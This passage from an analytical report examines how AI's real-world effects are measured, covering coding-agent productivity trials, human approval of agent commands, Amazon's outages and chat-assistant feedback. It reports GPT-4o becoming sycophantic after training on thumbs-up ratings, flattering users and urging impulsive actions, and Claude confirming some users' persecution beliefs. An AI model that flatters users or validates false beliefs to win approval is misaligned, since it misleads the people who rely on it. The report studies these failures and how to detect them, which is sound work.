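How AI-generated code compares with human code depends on the stage at which failures are counted. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), AI-generated code failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, but developers reverted it only about 0.9 times as often. The paper attributes this to automated checks and reviewers catching the serious errors in time. The result is reassuring about the combination of AI, checks and reviewers, but a company that relaxed its checks because of the low revert rate would be removing the likely reason for it.

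Results also vary by agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human changes, and changes by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. Developers may give different agents different kinds of work, so these figures can't be used to rank the agents, but the variation is a good reason for a company to log which agent it used.

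### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known attempt to measure developers' speed directly is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of tools from February to June 2025, run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

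Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The slowdown was measured with older tools and a small group of developers who knew their code so well that an assistant could add little. The gap of nearly 40 percentage points between their estimate and the measured result remains more relevant, as a warning against relying on self-reports. These developers had just done the work, some of it with AI and some without, and still thought AI had made them faster. An employer who relied on a survey would have reported that AI saved time when it had slowed the work.

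### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, pointed towards a speedup. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

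Both ranges include no effect. But the original group's shift from 19% slower to 18% faster is hard to explain by chance alone (p ≈ 0.02 on a rough test). However, not everyone in that group took part again.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

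In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on the other 40, or 23% overall. If developers withhold those 40 from the trial, it measures a saving of only 5%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the longest, the no-AI group would look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any single task had taken.

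METR therefore believes the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), supports this. It found a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the kind they were most inclined to withhold from the experiment.

METR is considering other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to go without AI. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, but those tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would also make them less selective about the tasks they submit, but it would drive away even more of the people who value AI most.

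Companies face the same difficulty once all their developers use AI. They can still randomise which version of an agent developers get, or which review rules apply, since few people would refuse to work under those conditions. This would show whether a particular change helped, which is the more practical question, but it wouldn't measure the total benefit of AI.

### How much faster developers are now

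The newest evidence shows that AI speeds developers up, but estimates of the speedup range from a few per cent to severalfold. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration", unlike those of early 2025.

The largest workplace study covered here comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers access to Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted throughout the four-month study, so brief enthusiasm is unlikely to explain it.

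Unlike the support agents in the staggered rollout, Microsoft's engineers chose whether and when to start using coding agents. Those who had created at least two pull requests a week beforehand had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none, so users and non-users already differed. Engineers may also have started just as a busy project began. And since they already had older AI tools, the 24% measures what coding agents added to those tools, not the total effect of using AI.

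Self-reports give much higher figures. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The speed estimate can exceed the value estimate because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI.

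METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Logs of what agents did can also be used to estimate time savings. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on their real gain, because it covers only the work they chose to give the agent. For example, if AI does 40% of a developer's work ten times as fast and the other 60% is unchanged, all the work together takes 64% as long (0.60 + 0.04), so the developer is about 1.6 times as fast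 overall.

Survey results conflict on whether the benefits are growing. METR's respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. But in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The two surveys had different respondents. Developers who have used AI for years may also no longer remember how long a task takes without it.

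In a more ambitious study, METR spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research across Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it measures progress in models, not how quickly developers finish tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

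### Throughput and stability

Faster coding helps a company only if the software keeps working. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys developers each year about how quickly and efficiently teams deliver changes (throughput) and how often those changes go wrong (instability). Measures of instability include the change failure rate, which is the share of deployments that break something and need an immediate fix, and the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a fault.

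DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links AI use to higher throughput and higher instability. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that the link with throughput was negative a year earlier. This reversal is consistent with the improvement in AI tools between METR's two trials.

DORA's findings rest on nearly 5,000 survey responses, along with interviews and other qualitative data. The same people reported how much they used AI and how well their teams delivered, so those enthusiastic about AI may have overstated both. This bias can't easily explain the link between AI use and instability, since enthusiasts have little reason to exaggerate failures. But teams that use more AI may differ in other ways, such as by working on newer products that break more often. The survey shows that AI use and instability are correlated, but a company would need its own deployment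 records to learn whether one causes the other.

In May 2026, DORA followed this with a report on the return on investment from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) describes the report's J-curve, in which productivity dips for one to three months before it rises. A company that judged a tool after six weeks could therefore reject one that would have later raised productivity. In the report's model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026).

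A small rise in the failure rate can mean many more failures if the number of changes also grows. If a team goes from 100 changes a month with a 5% failure rate to 124 with a 6% rate, its monthly failures rise from 5 to about 7.4, an increase of nearly half. A company needs both the total, which customers notice, and the rate, which better reflects the quality of each change.

Telemetry, the data that development software records automatically, doesn't rely on people's memory. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the developers' output. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has an interest in finding problems that need measuring. The trends also have no comparison group.

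Headline figures like these also need checking against one another. The J-curve post reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by about half (1.6 / 3.42 = 0.47), but the post also reports that throughput rose. The two figures must come from different samples or different ways of averaging.

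The growth in the volume of code changes alone was enough to make Spotify refine its quality controls. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company reviewed these controls and changed its testing, system monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases. Twice as many changes at the same failure rate would mean twice as many failures, even if AI-assisted code were as good as human code.

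### Approvals and interruptions

Developers who use agents judge the agents' actions as well as the finished code. By default, Claude Code has asked for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions to examine how people use automatic approval and interruption. New users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

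People may have become complacent and stopped checking, or they may have sensibly stopped approving trivial steps one by one and now watch for moments when the agent needs correcting. The rise in interruptions seems to support the second explanation, but part of it may come from turning off approval requests. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone who has turned off the requests can only interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise even if people corrected the agent as often as before. Adding refusals and interruptions together would give a fairer comparison. The Decoder doubts that experienced users intervene much more, and even they leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

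Anthropic also notes that users may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves as they learn what the agent can do. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it and may have trusted it more from the beginning, so researchers need to follow the same users over time.

Later figures give more support to the idea that users are complacent, at least about individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the approval rates of a user who catches every dangerous request and a user who catches none will differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

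Anthropic commissioned a coding study with a known right answer. One permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command, which testers should have refused. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) did so, which means the over-reliance rate was about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline looks like fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers at work may well be more careful. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a manual approval is worth much simply because a person gave it.

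Claude Code users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposes. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they think it is unsafe, but the figure suggests that they think about decisions that seem important. People could be complacent about single commands while still paying attention to the overall direction of the work.

Several kinds of data would help separate the two readings.

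| What to measure | If users have grown complacent | If users step in when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous actions | Users catch fewer as they gain experience | They catch as many as before, or more |
| Timing of interruptions | Unrelated to risk, or after the damage | Mostly before risky or mistaken actions |
| Tasks they approve automatically | All kinds | Mostly those that are easy to undo |
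| Harmful actions that nobody stopped | More per session | No more per session |

A company could collect the first of these safely by changing only the displayed request, as Anthropic did, and never running the dangerous command. It could also assign approval settings at random for low-risk work and compare how much of the agent's output developers later had to undo. Anthropic responded by replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which became the default for many users' new sessions from 14 August 2026. Anthropic sells the product and organised the test, so other companies have good reason to repeat the test on their own staff.

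### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Amazon blamed the outage on an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. It then called engineers to a meeting about recent failures. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, best practices and safeguards for some new uses of AI were not yet fully in place.

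According to the Financial Times, the executive Dave Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon disputed much of this, telling Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that no such sign-off requirement existed. It also described the meeting as a regular weekly review.

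The outage and the meeting are not in doubt, but there is still dispute over how many incidents involved AI and whether Amazon changed its review rules. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says Amazon traced the AI-related incident to an engineer who acted on inaccurate information. If that information came from an AI tool, the incident was a case of over-reliance even though AI wrote none of the code. An incident log that records only who wrote the faulty code would not show that over-reliance.

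To judge whether AI makes changes riskier, a team that counts AI-related incidents also needs to know what share of all changes AI assists. If 8 of 10 incidents follow AI-assisted changes, and AI assists 80% of all changes, those changes are no riskier than the rest. If AI assists only half, they are four times as risky.

A sign-off rule would also be hard to evaluate from incident counts alone. Senior engineers with a long queue of changes might start approving them by habit, as Anthropic's testers did. Some developers might stop labelling their work as AI-assisted to avoid the wait, which would make AI-related incidents appear to fall. To test the rule, a company could apply it to a random half of its teams and compare all incidents between the two halves, regardless of label.

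## General chat assistants: user approval as a guide to changes

Companies that run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude closely watch whether users like the answers, because the outcomes are hard to track. Faulty code eventually breaks something that a company can log, but if someone takes bad advice about a job or a marriage, the assistant's company will probably never find out. People also use these assistants for everything from recipes to legal disputes, so no single outcome measure would suit every use.

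### What the company can measure

Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and some also see two answers and choose one. The company can also count how often people return. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that people return because ChatGPT is useful. Some may also return because they depend on it.

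A company compares two versions of a model by running an A/B test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version. The results come quickly. Detecting a rise in thumbs-up ratings from 70% to 71% takes about 32,600 ratings per version, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If 1% of them rated one answer a week, OpenAI would receive almost 30,000 ratings an hour.

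Companies also use language models to classify conversations. Anthropic's tool, Clio, labels each conversation, groups similar ones and writes a summary of each group, so researchers can study patterns without reading anyone's chats. Clio could count the conversations in which people ask about a medicine, but it couldn't show whether they took it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

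### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a change meant to improve ChatGPT made it worse. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and newer data.

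| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI chose to release the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

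Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, it answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. OpenAI says that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

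By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check because ratings had become a target, as Penda's "left in red" rate had. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to win a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better.

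The expert testers provided a more independent check, but accounts of their warning differ. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

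OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour and personality problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of small updates. Being able to block a release over such problems matters most, because testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had before it released this update. But testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI could learn how far to trust such warnings by recording them for every release and comparing them with how the release turned out.

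Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. An A/B test comparing the withdrawn version with the restored one would not have revealed a fault that both shared.

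### How rewarding approval can reward agreement

OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose a user describes a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total reward, then

honest answer = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

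flattering answer = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w*

The honest answer scores higher when *w* is below 0.4. It scores 0.71 against 0.66 when *w* is 0.3, but 0.65 against 0.70 when *w* is 0.5. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer the training favours.

In the next invented example, 1,000 users each ask about something they already believe, and 700 of them are right. They give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that contradict them. When the assistant agrees with them, all the users who are right accept the answer, as do 90% of those who are wrong. When it contradicts them, 60% accept the answer if it is correct and 30% accept it if it is wrong.

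| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are right | 660 | 690 |
| Contradicts users who are right | 40 | 10 |
| Contradicts users who are wrong | 240 | 90 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 60 | 210 |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 71.6% | 77.0% |
| Agreement rate | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Over-reliance | 66 of 100 (66%) | 192 of 220 (87%) |
| Users who end up with the right answer | 838 | 772 |

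Users like the new version more and follow its advice more often, yet fewer of them end up with the right answer. The new version gives wrong advice more than twice as often, and users are less likely to reject it. Most of the wrong advice now consists of agreeing with users, which gives them little reason to check it.

There is some evidence that user approval and model ability did not improve together at OpenAI. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' preferences showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*.

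### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of problems than flattery. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of "disempowerment potential". Anthropic's summary of the study reports how often conversations were rated severe.

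| Kind of potential | What it covers | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms false beliefs or makes things up | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users who believed others were persecuting them that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

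Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The researchers could see this only when users mentioned it in the same conversation, so they think the true rates are probably higher.

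The severe rates are rough because small classification errors matter a lot when cases are rare. The classifier's ratings of 50 conversations matched one person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. But moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the classifier labelled a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe cases it reported. The initial filter also causes some undercounting, since it removed about 12% of moderate or severe cases in a separate test. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own counts of mental health emergencies.

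To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it.

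A change in which conversations people rate could also produce a rise. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 30 worrying ones and 400 complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share goes from 3% to 4.3% with no increase in worrying conversations. The researchers found that rates also rose within topics such as relationships, so a shift between topics isn't the whole explanation. But different people may have started rating conversations on those topics, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

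### How users rated those conversations

For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users may have liked the validation, or people with personal problems may rate more generously than people with coding problems. Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics, which makes the second explanation less likely. They had no ratings from the same users for more challenging answers.

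Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values. This shouldn't reassure a company much, because the classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, so ratings are least useful as a warning when users don't notice the error. Users also approve nearly all requests from coding agents, and in both settings a high approval rate can hide the most important cases.

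In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but someone who still believes a false claim a year later may still be satisfied.

Training on preferences doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the best using a preference model, which scores answers and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much, so a broader training signal may avoid pushing a model towards agreement.

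### What a transcript leaves out

Identical conversations can have very different outcomes. A user who asks Claude to write a break-up message may be avoiding a decision, or may have made it weeks ago with a friend's help. A conversation that looks like delusion may be fiction. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user across conversations or see whether a harmless-looking one was the user's tenth that day.

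GPT-4o's users gave conflicting accounts of how it affected them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. A California judge has consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Transcripts can show what the model wrote to these people, but not what would have happened without it.

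Following users over time is more informative, though it doesn't necessarily show what causes the outcomes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Those who used it most had the worst outcomes on average, but people may use a chatbot more because they are already lonely. MIT Media Lab recommends combining usage data with controlled experiments.

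Experiments have started to measure how AI use affects people. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which sycophantic models made people less willing to repair a conflict. They also cite two randomised trials, by Kirk and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues, that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI. A company could test its own releases this way by randomly assigning consenting users to one of two versions and asking them weeks later what they did and whether they regret it. Anthropic has proposed follow-up interviews, which would also need a comparison group.

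### What user feedback is good for

OpenAI's testing missed how serious the problem with GPT-4o was, and feedback from users helped expose it within three days. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also try far more situations than any team of testers could think of, and they notice changes in tone that nobody has written a test for.

User feedback is most useful when it leads a company to a specific failure that someone can examine. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) describes a test built from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on this test than GPT-5.5 Instant. A separate grading model with web access checks the facts, so the new model can't score well just by pleasing people, but the test contains only errors that a user noticed.

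Anthropic uses feedback in a similar way to test for sycophancy. It takes conversations in which an earlier Claude model was sycophantic and which users shared through the feedback button. The new model continues each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. This makes the test harder, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have written.

### What laboratories have added since

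In spring 2026, Anthropic used Clio on a sample of 1 million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, and in 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the 38,000 but about a third of the sycophantic cases. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not.

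Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations based on the ways users pushed back, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. In the test with shared conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Versions of Claude graded the answers in both training and evaluation, so a form of sycophancy that Claude fails to recognise could go undetected in both.

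Reducing sycophancy can also lower user approval. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI quickly gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that this was partly because the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

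OpenAI added emotional reliance to its release tests in October 2025, according to its addendum to the GPT-5 system card. By August 2026, it was also simulating long conversations in which a difficult user reacts to each answer. The tests measure the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
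| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

These tests measure whether the model encourages dependence, not whether users become dependent. Only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant, but there the share of messages breaking the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, because live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers on any of the three topics.

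As in April 2025, OpenAI gave favourable live results more weight than a warning from another test. This time it was counting bad answers instead of relying on users' approval, which is a much better reason for confidence. But the experiment could have missed the problem if it was too small, and OpenAI does not report its size. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations concerns self-harm, and the share of these with a bad answer triples, as it did in the simulations. Detecting this would take about 240,000 conversations per version, even with a perfect classifier. Bad answers are probably rarer in ordinary use, because OpenAI made the simulations deliberately hard. If they were ten times rarer, the experiment would need about 2.4 million conversations per version. OpenAI says it will keep monitoring after launch to find out why the two tests gave different results. ChatGPT's ordinary traffic will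 quickly supply enough conversations for that, but users will already be receiving the new model's answers.

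## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven areas, organisations could quickly see what people did with the AI's output. They usually took longer to learn what happened to the patient, defendant, customer or user, and with courts and chat assistants they often never found out.

| Case | Process or early measure | Outcome measure | Delay | Comparison used | What changed | Main remaining doubt |
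|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clinics | "Left in red" rate | Treatment failure | 14 days | Random half of clinicians without the tool | Triggers, thresholds, speed, coaching | Whether better notes mean healthier patients |
| Sepsis alerts | Responses to alerts, early treatment | Deaths in hospital | Days to weeks | Mostly before-and-after | Thresholds, who receives the alert | How many deaths the alerts prevented |
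| Cancer screening | Detection rate | Interval cancers, later bowel cancer | Two years or more | Random assignment, AI-off days, doctors' own choice | Little so far | Whether doctors lose skill, and whether extra detections help |
| Pretrial courts | Agreement with the score | Missed hearings, new arrests | Until the case ends, or never if detained | Random half of cases without the score | Nothing documented | Whether the trials missed a small benefit |
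| Customer support | Share of suggestions used | Repeat contacts | Days | Staggered rollout, random half of agents | Klarna brought people back | Why quality fell among the best agents |
| Software | Acceptance and approval rates | Failed changes, incidents | Minutes to years | Random tasks without AI, adopters against others | Quality controls, automated approval | How much of the extra speed yields working software |
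| Chat assistants | Thumbs-up ratings | What users go on to do | Often never known | A/B tests of ratings | Release tests, training data | Whether users are better off |

### What exposed over-reliance and lost skill

Ordinary logs seldom revealed over-reliance, because they record agreement with good and bad advice in the same way. Most of the useful evidence came from tasks with known right answers, comparison with a group working without the AI, or periods when the AI was switched off.

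Reviewers who know the right answers can measure over-reliance directly. Such checks showed that Penda's clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful responses from the first version of AI Consult, and that Anthropic's testers let through about 86% of dangerous commands. Reviewers can also count the benefits. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), which studied that first version, reports that clinicians fully removed a risk from their notes in 118 visits, while harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67. Some of those 67 notes contained the mistake before the clinician saw the advice, so the tool probably removed more risks than it added.

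Comparing people who have the AI with a group who don't shows how much of people's agreement with the AI is caused by having it. In Dane County, it was only a small part. Without its control group, Alibaba could not have linked the rise in repeat contacts among its top-rated agents to the tool.

Switching the AI off shows what people can still do alone. Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas without it than they had before they started using it, whereas support agents at the American software company stayed fast during outages. Penda had a proxy that didn't require an outage, because the model checks each field after the clinician fills it in, so its first response covers work done before any advice on that field. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% in the shadow group. The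 clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts, but because the same model produced both the alerts and the ratings, they may partly have learned to write notes that it rates well.

People found a few problems in simpler ways. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within days, and Penda's staff found the slow responses by watching clinicians work. Over-reliance is harder to notice because people who follow bad advice usually believe it, so asking them is of limited use. Penda's clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight.

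### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation that lacks right answers can create some by inserting known mistakes. Airports do this because real weapons are so rare in luggage that they could not otherwise measure how well security staff detect them.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener inspects the bag as usual and then learns whether they caught the planted threat. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules require screeners with too low a rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The planted images also help keep screeners alert, since people miss more threats when threats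 are rare.

The hit rate is less informative when the fakes are unconvincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. After correcting for how they sampled the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun where no terrorist would hide it. If screeners caught all of those, their hit rate on the convincing images would be (88 − 34)/66, or about 82%. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. An airport could therefore get a more trustworthy hit rate by counting only bags, but that rate would not cover trays.

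In a simulation, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients to test whether doctors would catch them. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error, such as failing to recognise signs of a blood clot. Only one physician corrected all four. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe.

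For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent it unedited, but Epocrates reports that 65% to 75% failed to deal with the error properly. So roughly 30% edited the message and still left the error in. A hospital that took edits as a sign of careful review would have wrongly counted those messages as carefully reviewed.

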